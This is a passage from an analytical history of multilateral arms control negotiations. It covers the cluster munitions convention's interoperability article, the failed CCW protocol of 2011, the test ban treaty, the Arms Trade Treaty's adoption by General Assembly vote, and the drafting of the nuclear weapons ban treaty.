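The second bargain concerned interoperability, the ability of allied forces to operate together. Article 1 forbids a party to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty bans. A Canadian officer planning an operation with American forces might break that rule if the Americans then used cluster munitions. The State Department's Stephen Mull told reporters that the draft would in effect stop American ships from joining allies in disaster relief, because most US units had the weapon in their inventories. The claim puzzled officials from other NATO countries, but they did want legal protection for their personnel.

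Article 21 gives them that protection. Its third paragraph allows parties and their personnel, "notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1", to take part in military operations with states outside the treaty that "might engage in" banned activities. The fourth paragraph still bars a party from developing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using cluster munitions itself, and from expressly requesting their use where the choice of munitions is "within its exclusive control". In return, the first two paragraphs require each party to encourage outside states to join, to tell its allies about its obligations and to make its "best efforts" to discourage them from using the weapon.

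Britain asked for one more concession, an explicit right to host foreign forces that engaged in banned activities. American bases on British territory, including Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, probably held cluster munitions, and Britain was legally responsible for those bases. Many delegations thought such a right would let states evade the whole treaty. On the evening of 27 May, Britain accepted a text that did not mention hosting.

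The Cluster Munition Coalition, the main alliance of campaigners, sharply criticised Article 21. The article's wording allows a party's commander to ask an ally for an air strike, knowing that the ally may use cluster bombs, as long as the ally chooses the weapon. The article also leaves open whether the ban on assistance covers foreign stockpiles or the transit of munitions. Grip reports that Norway takes a restrictive view of assistance and Britain a looser one. On the last day of negotiations, the campaigners asked for clearer language on assistance in Article 1. Canada refused any further change, and the Irish president of the conference, Dáithí Ó Ceallaigh, left the text as it was.

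Defenders of Article 21 reply that NATO members would have stayed out without it. The Irish team knew by the second week that it could get a treaty without Britain, but feared that other allies with stockpiles would then find it harder to join. The landmine ban casts some doubt on this defence, since most NATO members accepted that ban without any such article and dealt with the problem in unilateral statements. But cluster munitions were a bigger difficulty because American forces carried them routinely. The allies' membership was also valuable, since Germany had declared 67 million submunitions and Britain 39 million, and by mid-2011 each had destroyed more than half. Article 21 weakened the ban on assistance but left the duty to destroy stockpiles untouched, so it was worth accepting if those allies would not have joined without it.

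Ó Ceallaigh presented the full text on 28 May as a package that nobody should reopen. Lebanon still insisted that the treaty "strongly" encourage past users to help clear what they had left behind. Britain agreed within two minutes, and Ó Ceallaigh inserted the word as a "correction". Zambia, speaking for the African group, accepted the package but warned that the group would reconsider if anyone else reopened it. The conference adopted the convention without a vote on 30 May, eighteen months after Støre's announcement. It opened for signature in Oslo that December and entered into force on 1 August 2010, after thirty ratifications. The encyclopedia entry *Convention on Cluster Munitions* listed 112 parties in March 2026, a year after Lithuania's withdrawal took effect.

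### The weaker protocol in the CCW

The CCW continued its own work on cluster munitions, which the Oslo process had prompted. The powers absent from Oslo took part, so the two methods can be compared directly. According to *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, a background paper by the British campaign group Article 36, the United States reversed its opposition to a CCW negotiation in 2007 in reaction to Oslo. That November the CCW's parties agreed to "negotiate a proposal" that would balance military and humanitarian considerations. They struggled even to agree on a definition. Borrie describes a one-page draft from January 2008 with forty square brackets and more than fifty possible readings.

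The talks moved forward in 2010, when their Philippine chair, Jesus Domingo, proposed a ban on some cluster munitions made before 1980. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Draft Protocol on cluster munitions* (2011) extended the ban to all cluster munitions made before 1980 and prohibited their use, acquisition and stockpiling. Newer munitions could stay in service indefinitely if their submunitions had at least one safeguard, such as a self-destruct device. The draft also exempted any munition designed to leave no more than one per cent of its submunitions unexploded.

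States could keep newer munitions that failed these tests for eight years after the protocol entered into force, and could extend that period by four years. The CCW Fourth Review Conference's *Draft Protocol on Cluster Munitions* (2011), a revision from the last week of talks, allowed states to use such munitions during the deferral only to defend their territory or honour existing security agreements, and only with a senior commander's approval. The limits on transfers were stricter and could not be deferred. No party could transfer a munition made before 1980, or a newer one without the required safeguards.

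Supporters of the draft protocol cited large shares of world stocks. In its opening statement at the November 2011 review conference, *Now is the Time to Conclude a Legally Binding CCW Protocol* (2011), the United States said that major users and producers outside the Oslo treaty held 85 to 90 per cent. The protocol might have regulated these states' stocks, but it would not have banned most of them at once. Only national figures are available for the older munitions covered by the 1980 rule. The United States said the rule would cover more than two million of its munitions, according to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*. That is a little over a third of the American total, which Docherty (2011), a researcher at Human Rights Watch, puts at nearly 5.5 million. She questioned whether the American count included weapons already set aside for disposal. Ukraine expected to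 lose more than 60 per cent of its 700,000 tons.

Many parties to the Oslo treaty thought these numbers measured the wrong thing, because munitions more than thirty years old were unlikely to be used and destroying them would save few civilians. Norway's delegate, Steffen Kongstad, cited evidence that 90 per cent of victims were civilians, whatever year the munitions were produced. The draft meant little change for the United States in particular, whose 2008 policy already required a failure rate below one per cent after 2018. The objectors also complained that successive chairs had ignored their proposals, including an alternative draft from Austria, Mexico and Norway.

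They mainly feared that a second, lower standard would make the weapon acceptable again. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official in charge of disarmament, said the Oslo states were being asked, through the draft, for a "seal of approval for continued use". Germany had called the draft an intermediate step towards a full ban. Human Rights Watch (2011) replied that no state outside the Oslo treaty had promised to treat it as one, and that several had described it as the end point.

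On the final afternoon, 25 November 2011, the United States tried to meet this objection by cutting the rules on use out of the text. Its amendments, listed in the CCW Fourth Review Conference's *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011), deleted the word "use" from the bans on both older and newer munitions, along with the limits on use during the deferral and a separate article protecting civilians. Critics could no longer say that the protocol authorised use of the weapon, but it would no longer have prohibited use either. After a fifty-minute break, Costa Rica declared on behalf of fifty states, including itself, that there was no consensus, and the president dropped the draft.

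Small and middle-sized states that had gone outside the CCW to escape the veto came back and used it against a text that the United States, India and Israel were ready to accept. Poland's delegate complained of "obstructionism" by a group that was not even a majority. Under a two-thirds rule, with all 114 CCW parties voting, the objectors would have needed 39 votes to defeat the protocol. They may not have had them, because some of the fifty states were not parties.

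### Whether refusing was wise

The Oslo states disagreed about the draft. France, a party to the ban, argued that regulating a weapon does not legitimise it, just as a ceiling on emissions does not legitimise pollution. The draft stated that it did not affect any state's duties under the Oslo treaty. Israel's delegate added that the draft could not be a step backwards for states outside that treaty, since only the general laws of war restricted their use of the weapon. The Irish government, which had hosted the Dublin conference, told parliament that it had seen value in strong, binding commitments for states that could not yet join the ban, provided these were compatible with the ban (Oireachtas, 2012).

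The case for refusing the text was strongest on the use of cluster munitions. The last American version set no limits on use, and even the version before it would have let states keep substandard munitions until about 2025 if it had entered into force in 2013. Adoption alone would also not have bound any state. But the United States, Russia, China and India had all ratified the CCW's previous protocol, so it was reasonable to expect some of them to ratify a text that suited them.

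The objectors gave up more on transfers and destruction. The American amendments left the transfer rule intact. As worded, it would have barred the United States, had it joined, from giving Ukraine shells that lacked safeguards, which it began doing in 2023. A binding protocol would also have been harder to abandon than the "voluntary policy" that the American delegation promised to continue after the talks failed. The Pentagon dropped the policy's 2018 deadline in 2017.

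France's delegate called the decision a gamble that the stigma created by the Oslo treaty would be enough to restrain the states outside it. A protocol might have weakened that stigma, though nobody can measure by how much. It might also have given hesitant governments a less demanding alternative to the full ban. This second risk looks small in retrospect, because Argentina, Estonia, Finland, India, Israel, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, which all regretted the failure in 2011, have stayed out of the Oslo treaty even without a protocol to join instead. On this evidence the refusal was probably a mistake. The objectors could have bargained for the rules on transfer and destruction, refused to endorse any rule that permitted use, and kept their own ban as it was.

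## The test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty: blocked texts passed by the General Assembly

The CCW's cluster munitions protocol failed after fifty states objected to it. Objections in consensus forums also blocked treaties on nuclear testing and the arms trade, but supporters took those texts to the General Assembly, where a majority adopted each one within weeks.

### The test ban, 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, including those for civilian purposes. Members of the CD negotiated it in Geneva from 1994 until India blocked it in August 1996. India wanted the nuclear powers to commit to a timetable for disarmament, and it objected to a clause that kept the treaty from entering into force unless India ratified it. India also kept the CD from sending the text to New York. Australia's ambassador to the United Nations, Richard Butler, then announced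 that his government would submit the treaty itself, according to IPS's *Nuclear Test Ban Will Come Before United Nations* (1996).

The Assembly had prepared for this in December 1995, when its members declared themselves ready to reopen the subject before the next session to endorse a treaty (UN General Assembly, *CTBT Resolution Adopted by the United Nations General Assembly*, 1996). On 10 September 1996 they adopted the text by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty*, 1996). India, Bhutan and Libya voted against, and all five recognised nuclear powers voted in favour. Egypt complained to the Assembly that the CD might have settled some of the disputed points with more time. More time would probably not have won over India, whose chief negotiator said on the day of the vote that his country would never sign.

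The clause that India disliked, Article XIV, brings the treaty into force only 180 days after all 44 listed states have ratified it. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, explains in *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* that these are the members of the CD that had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a clause that would cover India, Israel and Pakistan, which are all on the list, because they did not want to give up testing for good while those three countries stayed free to test. Malaysia supported the resolution but warned, according to a meeting report on ScienceBlog (1996), that the clause gave certain states a veto and would keep the treaty from taking full effect in the foreseeable future.

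Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but the treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs. Reaching Critical Will's *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* lists the nine states as China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. None of the 44 states has ratified since Indonesia in 2012.

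The General Assembly adopted the test ban treaty in 1996 despite India's opposition, but under Article XIV the treaty cannot enter into force until India and 43 other named states have all ratified it. The signatories have meanwhile built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, though nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

### Mandates for an arms trade treaty, 2006–2012

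The Arms Trade Treaty sets rules that governments must follow when deciding whether to let conventional weapons, from rifles to warships, cross their borders. It does not ban any weapon. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Finland, Japan, Kenya and Britain sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2006. Peter Woolcott, the Australian diplomat who presided over the last round of talks, recounts the next steps in *Arms Trade Treaty*. About a hundred governments sent in their views in 2007, a group of experts met in 2008, and a working group open to all states met twice in 2009 without making any recommendation.

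The United States at first opposed the project, casting the only vote against the resolutions of 2006 and 2008, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Arms Trade Treaty*. China, India and Russia were among the 19 states that abstained in 2008. The Obama administration changed course in 2009 on the condition that the negotiators decide by consensus. The sponsors agreed in order to bring the largest arms exporter into the negotiations, and in December 2009 the Assembly called a four-week conference for 2012 with consensus as its rule. This gave a veto to every state that took part, including those that had never wanted a treaty.

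The conference opened in July 2012 almost two days late, because delegates could not agree on the status of Palestine and the Holy See, and it had no programme of work until 9 July. Its president, Roberto García Moritán of Argentina, presented a complete draft on 26 July, the day before the talks were due to end. On the last day the United States became the first state to ask for more time, and others joined it (Abramson, 2013, *UN General Assembly Adopts Arms Trade Treaty In Overwhelming Vote*). The request had some justification after such a late start, but it ended the conference without a treaty.

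That December the Assembly arranged a second and final conference for 18 to 28 March 2013. The mandate, in the UN General Assembly's *The arms trade treaty* (2013), kept the consensus rule and made the July draft the basis for the talks. But its seventh paragraph had a new provision, in which the Assembly decided "to remain seized of the matter during its sixty-seventh session" and called on the conference's president to report back as soon as possible after 28 March.

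This kept the subject on the Assembly's agenda until the following September and meant that the president would bring the result to the Assembly within days. If the conference failed, supporters would not have to ask for a new agenda item or wait for the autumn. Woolcott calls the paragraph an "off-ramp". According to Oxfam's *UN Diplomats agree to conclude Arms Trade Treaty negotiations in 2013*, campaigners had lobbied hard for it and understood from the start that it would allow a vote.

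### The block and the vote, March–April 2013

Woolcott had only nine working days. He appointed eleven facilitators to hold informal talks on parts of the text and issued three drafts, each stronger than the last by his own account. On the afternoon of 28 March he announced that the conference was ready to adopt the treaty. Iran's delegate raised a point of order and explained why he could not join a consensus, and North Korea and Syria followed. The United Nations' *Efforts to Replace Piecemeal System of Global Arms Restraint with Binding Treaty* describes the hours of argument that came next.

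Mexico proposed that the conference adopt the text anyway, arguing that the United Nations had no real definition of consensus. A few states, including Costa Rica and Japan, supported this at once. Syria's delegate read out a legal opinion that consensus meant adoption without formal objection, and noted that he had just formally objected. Russia had not blocked the treaty, but it called Mexico's idea an "unacceptable manipulation". Woolcott ruled that there was no consensus. Mexico's reading would have been hard to defend, since the United States had stopped the July draft under the same rule and nobody had questioned it then.

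Kenya then spoke for twelve countries, including Britain and the United States, and proposed taking the text to the General Assembly. The delegates adopted the conference's report to the Assembly by consensus, with a change that Iran had requested. In 1996 India had kept the CD from reporting to the Assembly, so Australia had to submit the test ban itself. In 2013 the mandate already required Woolcott to report, so the three objectors would have gained little by blocking the report as well.

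Five days later, on 2 April 2013, the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Angola had abstained and Cape Verde had not voted, but both later told the conference's secretariat that they had meant to vote in favour. The ATT Secretariat's *Treaty Status* therefore gives a corrected result of 156 to 3, with 22 abstentions.

Iran, North Korea and Syria voted against the Arms Trade Treaty. According to the United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say 'Yes'*, Iran complained that the treaty did not ban arms for foreign occupiers, and North Korea objected to exporters judging their customers' human rights records. Syria said the text did not stop anyone from arming terrorist groups.

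Several of the abstainers had similar complaints. *Russia Warns It May Not Sign Landmark UN Arms Treaty* (The Moscow Times, 2013) reported that Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, regretted the lack of a ban on arms for non-state groups. India found the provisions on terrorism weak and the obligations tilted against importers. According to an account from SIIS, a Shanghai research institute, Chinese officials supported the text but abstained because they thought a vote broke the principle of consensus and set a bad example for later arms control talks.

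### Forbidden transfers and risk assessments

The Arms Trade Treaty covers battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Each party must keep a national list of controlled arms and a system for licensing them. For each proposed deal, officials must ask two questions in order.

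Parties first check whether Article 6 forbids the transfer outright. A party may not authorise a transfer that would breach a Security Council arms embargo or the party's obligations under other treaties. It also may not authorise a transfer if it knows, when it decides, that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, attacks on civilians, or other war crimes as defined in agreements it has joined. The American delegate told the UN General Assembly that this last prohibition went further than existing law.

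The knowledge test is hard to meet, however, because a government seldom knows what a buyer will do with a weapon, and one that wants the sale can say it only suspected misuse. The list of war crimes also differs between parties. Switzerland pointed out that for members of the International Criminal Court the list includes the crimes in the court's statute, so a state that has joined fewer treaties is bound by fewer prohibitions.

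If Article 6 does not forbid an export, Article 7 requires officials to assess its risks. They must consider whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether someone could use the arms to commit or facilitate a serious violation of humanitarian or human rights law, or an act of terrorism or organised crime. They must also take into account the risk of violence against women and children. They then consider measures that might reduce the danger. If an "overriding risk" of any of these harms remains, they must refuse the export.

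Suppose a government wants to sell armoured vehicles to an army that has fired on protesters. It would examine the army's record, perhaps ask for assurances or offer training, and then judge the remaining risk. It must refuse the sale if that risk is "overriding", but the treaty does not define the word. New Zealand announced that it would read it as "substantial", which would require it to refuse in many such cases. Another exporter could decide that the risk must outweigh the sale's benefits for peace and security, and approve the same contract. No international body reviews the decision. Pakistan, which voted for the treaty, complained that it lacked a clear way to hold exporters to account.

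### What the bargaining did to the text

The word "overriding" entered the draft in July 2012, under the consensus rule, and nobody managed to remove it. Other weaknesses came from the same search for a text every state could accept. Ammunition and parts have separate articles, so exporters must assess them but need not report on them or guard against their diversion to unauthorised users. Parties must report their arms exports and imports to the secretariat each year but need not publish the reports. The Dutch negotiator Paul van den IJssel, who led the talks on this point, told Abramson there had been too much resistance. In several places the drafters only "encouraged" parties to do what many delegations had wanted to make compulsory.

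No wording on arms for non-state groups could have satisfied every government, and those on either side of the issue could veto the text. Russia, Syria and other countries wanted a ban on such transfers. The United States opposed it because it wanted to keep supplying Taiwan, which most states do not recognise. Other governments wanted the option of arming rebels, at a time when Britain and France were seeking to do so in Syria. The negotiators left the ban out, and Syria then cited the omission as a reason for objecting to the treaty.

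The consensus rule was not the only cause of these concessions. Exporters would also have resisted public reports and strict thresholds at a conference that decided by vote, and they could have stayed out of the treaty. Some provisions became stronger during the second round of consensus talks. Earlier drafts had allowed amendments only by consensus, but under the final text three quarters of the parties can adopt one if all efforts to reach consensus fail, starting six years after entry into force. New Zealand's delegate called the result "a good deal better" than the July draft. The Arms Trade Treaty blog's *We have an Arms Trade Treaty! But the hard work starts now* (2013) suggested thanking the United States for blocking agreement in 2012.

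It is harder to say why the text improved. Woolcott credits the political will that followed the disappointment of July. The off-ramp probably helped too, because a delegation that threatened to block the text in March risked seeing the General Assembly adopt it a few days later anyway. The delegation would then have lost both its veto and any changes it could have obtained in exchange for dropping its objection.

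### Who is in and who is out

*Status of Participation* (Solmirano 2026), a report for the Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat, lists 118 parties to the treaty in August 2026 and another 25 states that had signed but not ratified it. Membership varies widely by region. In the secretariat's grouping, 40 of 43 European states are parties, but only 11 of 48 states in Asia, which includes the Middle East.

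The table combines the secretariat's list with trade figures for 2021–25 from *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026). The figures measure the volume of major arms and leave out most small arms, which the treaty also covers.

| Largest exporters | Share of exports | Status | Largest importers | Share of imports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42% | Signed, then disavowed | Ukraine | 9.7% | Signed only |
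| France | 9.8% | Party | India | 8.2% | Outside |
| Russia | 6.8% | Outside | Saudi Arabia | 6.8% | Outside |
| Germany | 5.7% | Party | Qatar | 6.4% | Outside |
| China | 5.6% | Party | Pakistan | 4.2% | Outside |
| Italy | 5.1% | Party | Japan | 3.9% | Party |
| Israel | 4.4% | Signed only | Poland | 3.6% | Party |
| United Kingdom | 3.4% | Party | United States | 2.9% | Signed, then disavowed |
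| South Korea | 3.0% | Party | Kuwait | 2.8% | Outside |
| Spain | 2.3% | Party | Australia | 2.8% | Party |

Seven of the ten largest arms exporters are parties to the Arms Trade Treaty. But the parties among the 25 largest exporters together supplied only about 42 per cent of the world's major arms, the same share as the United States alone.

The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty in September 2013. Its chief negotiator, Thomas Countryman, had said that in his personal view the country would not need to change any law, policy or procedure. But the treaty could not win Senate approval. Thirty-six senators had already sponsored a resolution against it, calling it a risk to the constitutional right to bear arms, and 34 are enough to defeat a treaty. In 2019 the Trump administration announced that the United States did not intend to become a party, which ended its duties as a signatory.

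China joined the treaty in 2020, a year after the American announcement and seven years after abstaining in the vote. In October 2026 a Russian diplomat in Geneva said that Russia did not plan to join or to take part in the treaty's official events, according to the state outlet RT's *Россия отказалась присоединяться к Международному договору о торговле оружием* (2026). India promised in 2013 to assess the text fully and has not joined.

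None of the five largest arms importers is a party to the Arms Trade Treaty. Their absence matters less than the absence of exporters, because the seller has the duty to assess a sale. Pakistan is not a party, but it bought 80 per cent of its major arms from China, which now has to assess such sales. India bought 29 per cent from France, which is a party, and 40 per cent from Russia, which has no such duty. Saudi Arabia bought 77 per cent from the United States, which is not a party, so the treaty has no legal effect on most of its imports.

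### Any 50 states or 44 named ones

The Arms Trade Treaty needed ratification by any 50 states to enter into force. The July 2012 draft had set the number at 65, while many governments and campaigners wanted 30, as in the cluster munitions ban. Sweden's ambassador, Paul Beijer, told Abramson that his country had insisted on a fairly high number so that the treaty's principles would carry weight even without the great powers. The fiftieth ratification came in September 2014, and the treaty entered into force on 24 December, less than 21 months after the vote.

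No single state could have prevented or delayed this. The parties got a secretariat, annual meetings and binding rules, and China had a working treaty to join when it changed its mind. But the clause did not protect the parties against competitors. If a party refuses a sale under Article 7, Russia or the United States may make it instead.

By contrast, the test ban's clause means that none of the 44 states has to accept the ban before its rivals do, which probably helped to secure the votes and signatures of all five recognised nuclear powers in 1996. But any one of the 44 can hold up the treaty for all the others. A state can even regain this veto after giving it up, as Russia did when it revoked its ratification.

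If ratification by any 50 states had been enough, the test ban would have become law long ago for most of the countries that have ratified it, and they could have asked for inspections on one another's territory. It would still not bind the nine listed states whose ratification is missing, and without Article XIV, Britain, China or Russia might have refused to sign. The drafters had reason to care about particular states, since one country's test can lead its rival to test. But a shorter list would have met most of that concern, because nobody's security depended on ratification by all 44, which include Austria, Chile and Norway.

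### The great powers up to the last day

Woolcott argues that the negotiators secured the widest possible support for the Arms Trade Treaty by staying within the United Nations. The attendance record supports this. The United States had walked out of the landmine conference just before the end, and the United States, Russia, China and India did not attend the Dublin conference on the cluster munitions ban. All four negotiated on the Arms Trade Treaty until the final evening, and none voted against it.

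Countries that took part in making these treaties did not reliably join them. The United States co-sponsored the Arms Trade Treaty and voted for it, but later disavowed it. China disapproved of the vote and abstained, but later joined. All five recognised nuclear powers voted for the test ban, but only Britain and France have ratifications that still stand. China is the only one of the four great powers to have joined the Arms Trade Treaty, which is still a better result than the landmine and cluster munitions bans achieved, since none of the four has joined either. This is weak evidence for the consensus rule, though, because China thought the treaty's adoption violated that rule.

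This route has also never worked against the United States. When the United States blocked the draft in July 2012, more than a hundred governments wanted a treaty and could have brought the text to the Assembly that autumn. They chose another round of consensus talks instead, and called for a vote only after the United States had accepted the text and the remaining objectors were Iran, North Korea and Syria. India was a more powerful opponent in 1996, but all five recognised nuclear powers were on the other side. The United States defended both consensus and the vote, which a government can comfortably do as long as it expects to be in the majority. Countryman said that consensus remained important for defending American interests, and that a vote kept a few states that "fundamentally disagree with the purpose of the treaty" from blocking it.

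After the block of March 2013, campaigners concluded that later disarmament talks should avoid the consensus rule, as Reaching Critical Will (2013) argued the next day. Daniel Prins, the UN official who had been the conference's secretary-general, expected that another such block would strengthen their case. New Zealand's negotiator, Dell Higgie, doubted that much would change, because many states, "not just the biggest guys", like having a veto. It may also be harder to take a blocked text to the General Assembly a second time. A power that expects to be outvoted now knows that a promise to "remain seized of the matter" can lead to a vote there. It can refuse to attend unless the sponsors omit that promise, as the United States made its participation depend on consensus in 2009.

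## The nuclear weapons ban: a treaty negotiated without any nuclear-armed state

The sponsors of the Arms Trade Treaty called a vote only when no great power opposed them. Four years later, other governments used the General Assembly to open negotiations that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had all opposed. The negotiations produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted on 7 July 2017. None of the nine nuclear-armed states (the five recognised nuclear powers plus India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan) took part in the talks, and according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026), none has joined the treaty.

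### From humanitarian conferences to a mandate

Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions had focused on the harm these weapons did to civilians, and supporters of a nuclear ban took the same approach. Norway hosted a conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in Oslo in March 2013. Its chair concluded that no state or international body could adequately help the survivors of a nuclear explosion in a populated area. Mexico hosted a second conference in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria hosted a third in Vienna that December. Attendance rose from 127 states in Oslo to 158 in Vienna, where the United States and Britain joined.

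Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons when Austria pledged at Vienna to work to close the "legal gap" for nuclear weapons. More than 120 countries came to agree that states should stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons, according to Article 36's *UN talks conclude* (2016).

The existing forums were of little use to states that wanted a ban. The Conference on Disarmament had negotiated nothing since the test ban, and the review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty decide by consensus. In December 2015 the General Assembly voted to set up a working group open to all UN members. The group met in Geneva for 15 days between February and August 2016, chaired by Thani Thongphakdi of Thailand (UNIDIR, *Taking Forward Multilateral Nuclear Disarmament Negotiations*, 2016). Its task was to identify the legal measures and norms needed for a world without nuclear weapons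 (Nielsen, *2016 Open Ended Working Group*, 2016). The nuclear-armed states boycotted the group, but Australia and some NATO members attended and tried to dilute the result, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Ban treaty recommendation on its way to UN First Committee* (2016).

Delegates revised the most disputed paragraphs of the group's report several times, and many expected it to pass by consensus. On the last day, 19 August, Australia announced that it could not support the report and asked for a vote. The report passed by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions (Arms Control Association, *Group Seeks Nuclear Ban Negotiations*, 2016). *OEWG recommends the General Assembly ban nuclear weapons in 2017* (Acheson, 2016) counts at least 107 states in favour of talks. Only 103 states took part in the vote, so some supporters must have missed it.

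Australia's move also made the recommendation stronger. Supporters of a ban had accepted softer wording to keep the objectors from breaking consensus. Once Australia broke consensus anyway, they had no reason to keep that wording, and they amended the text from the floor.

A core group of Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa then took the proposal to the General Assembly. The supporters won four votes in less than a year:

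| Date | Body | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August 2016 | Working group, on its report | 68 | 22 | 13 |
| 27 October 2016 | First Committee, on the mandate | 123 | 38 | 16 |
| 23 December 2016 | General Assembly, on the mandate | 113 | 35 | 13 |
| 7 July 2017 | Negotiating conference, on the treaty | 122 | 1 | 1 |

In October the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against the mandate, China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea voted in favour. The United States had urged its NATO allies in writing to vote no, and all did except the Netherlands, which abstained.

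### Why a boycott could not stop the talks

The mandate placed the talks under the Assembly's rules, which allow votes, so no nuclear-armed state had a veto. Because every UN member could attend, opponents found it harder to dismiss the treaty as a private arrangement than they might have if it had come from a free-standing process. According to the United Nations' *UN Conference on Treaty to Prohibit Nuclear Weapons*, the talks took place over a day in February 2017, a week in March, and just over three weeks ending on 7 July. The Assembly had largely set these dates in advance.

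The opponents could not have stopped the treaty by attending either. To deny a two-thirds majority to a text with 122 supporters, they would have needed 62 votes against it, but only 35 states had voted against the mandate in December. By staying away, they gave up influence over the content. Elayne Whyte Gómez, the Costa Rican ambassador who presided, left contested proposals out of the final text to keep support broad. Thirty or forty sceptical delegations could have contested much more, and the conference had only four weeks to negotiate.

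The nuclear-armed states still had a reason to stay away, because taking part would have lent authority to a treaty they meant to reject. On the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would never join and would not accept that it reflected or contributed to customary law, which put them on record as objectors from the start.

Most American allies joined the boycott. UN News' *UN conference adopts treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2017) notes that many allies of the nuclear powers did not join the talks. Japan's delegate explained on the first day why his country would not take part. Norway, which had started the cluster munitions ban and hosted the first humanitarian conference, also stayed away. No NATO member helped to lead this process, although four members of the landmine core group had belonged to NATO.

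The Netherlands, whose parliament had insisted on attending, was the only NATO country to take part in the negotiations. On the last day, the Dutch delegation called for a vote and cast the only vote against the treaty. The delegates said that the text conflicted with their NATO obligations, contained unverifiable provisions and might undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Sanders-Zakre, 2017, *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*). Singapore abstained because the conference had not taken up its proposals.

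### What the treaty prohibits

Article 1 of the treaty forbids each party to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, transfer or receive nuclear weapons (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). It also forbids parties to use them or threaten to use them, which rules out nuclear deterrence, since deterrence consists of a threat.

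Two further clauses matter most to umbrella states, which have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's for their defence. A party may not allow anyone to station nuclear weapons on its territory, so Germany, for instance, could not join and keep the American bombs based there. A party also may not "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty bans. The cluster munitions ban has a similar clause, but its Article 21 allows joint military operations with states outside the treaty, and the nuclear ban has no equivalent. An umbrella state might be able to join and stay in its alliance, but it would have to stop helping to plan or support nuclear operations, and would probably have to give up the promise of nuclear protection as well.

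Cuba and Iran also supported a ban on financing nuclear weapons and on moving them through a party's territory, but Brazil and Mexico opposed it and Whyte Gómez left it out. Two days before the end, delegates also argued over whether to delete the right to withdraw. She kept it, but a party must give twelve months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. If it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the war is over. These conditions prevent a state from lawfully leaving at short notice to get the weapons in a crisis, although nobody could force such a state to comply.

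Under Articles 6 and 7, each party must also help people under its jurisdiction harmed by nuclear weapons use or testing, and take steps to clean up contaminated land. Other parties "in a position to do so" must assist. The drafters gave the affected country the primary duty because a treaty cannot bind the states that carried out the tests unless they join.

### How a nuclear-armed state could join

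Article 4 gives a nuclear-armed state two routes into the ban, which Sanders-Zakre calls "destroy and join" and "join and destroy". South Africa in effect showed that the first is possible by dismantling its small arsenal before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. A state that did the same today would then join the ban and cooperate with an international authority, which would verify that the state had permanently eliminated its nuclear weapons programme.

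The other route lets a state join while it still has nuclear weapons. It must take them off operational status immediately and, within 60 days, submit a plan for destroying them. It then negotiates the plan with the authority, and the parties approve it at their next meeting. At their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, the parties gave such a state ten years to destroy its weapons, with a possible extension of up to five years. They gave a state that hosts another state's nuclear weapons 90 days to have them removed.

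The authority does not exist yet. The treaty only requires the parties to designate one, and provides for an emergency meeting if a nuclear-armed state joins before then. A government considering either route therefore cannot know who would inspect its weapons plants or how. Inspection is also technically hard, because inspectors have to confirm that a warhead is real without learning how to build one. The states with the most relevant experience were absent from the talks.

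The drafters had a reasonable case for not specifying how to verify disarmament. Arsenals differ widely in size and secrecy, and inspectors would need a different arrangement for Russia than for North Korea. Because no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, the drafters could only have guessed at what each would accept, so they wrote the prohibition first and left the verification method for later. That omission meant the Dutch and others could fairly describe parts of the treaty as unverifiable.

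The drafters also disagreed about inspections in countries without nuclear weapons. Sweden and Switzerland wanted the treaty to mention the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access to look for hidden nuclear activity. Brazil refused to make it compulsory. Under the compromise in Article 3, each party must keep whatever safeguards it already has, and a party with none must accept the IAEA's older standard agreement. A state that gives up nuclear weapons must accept a stricter agreement that provides credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material.

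### Who has joined

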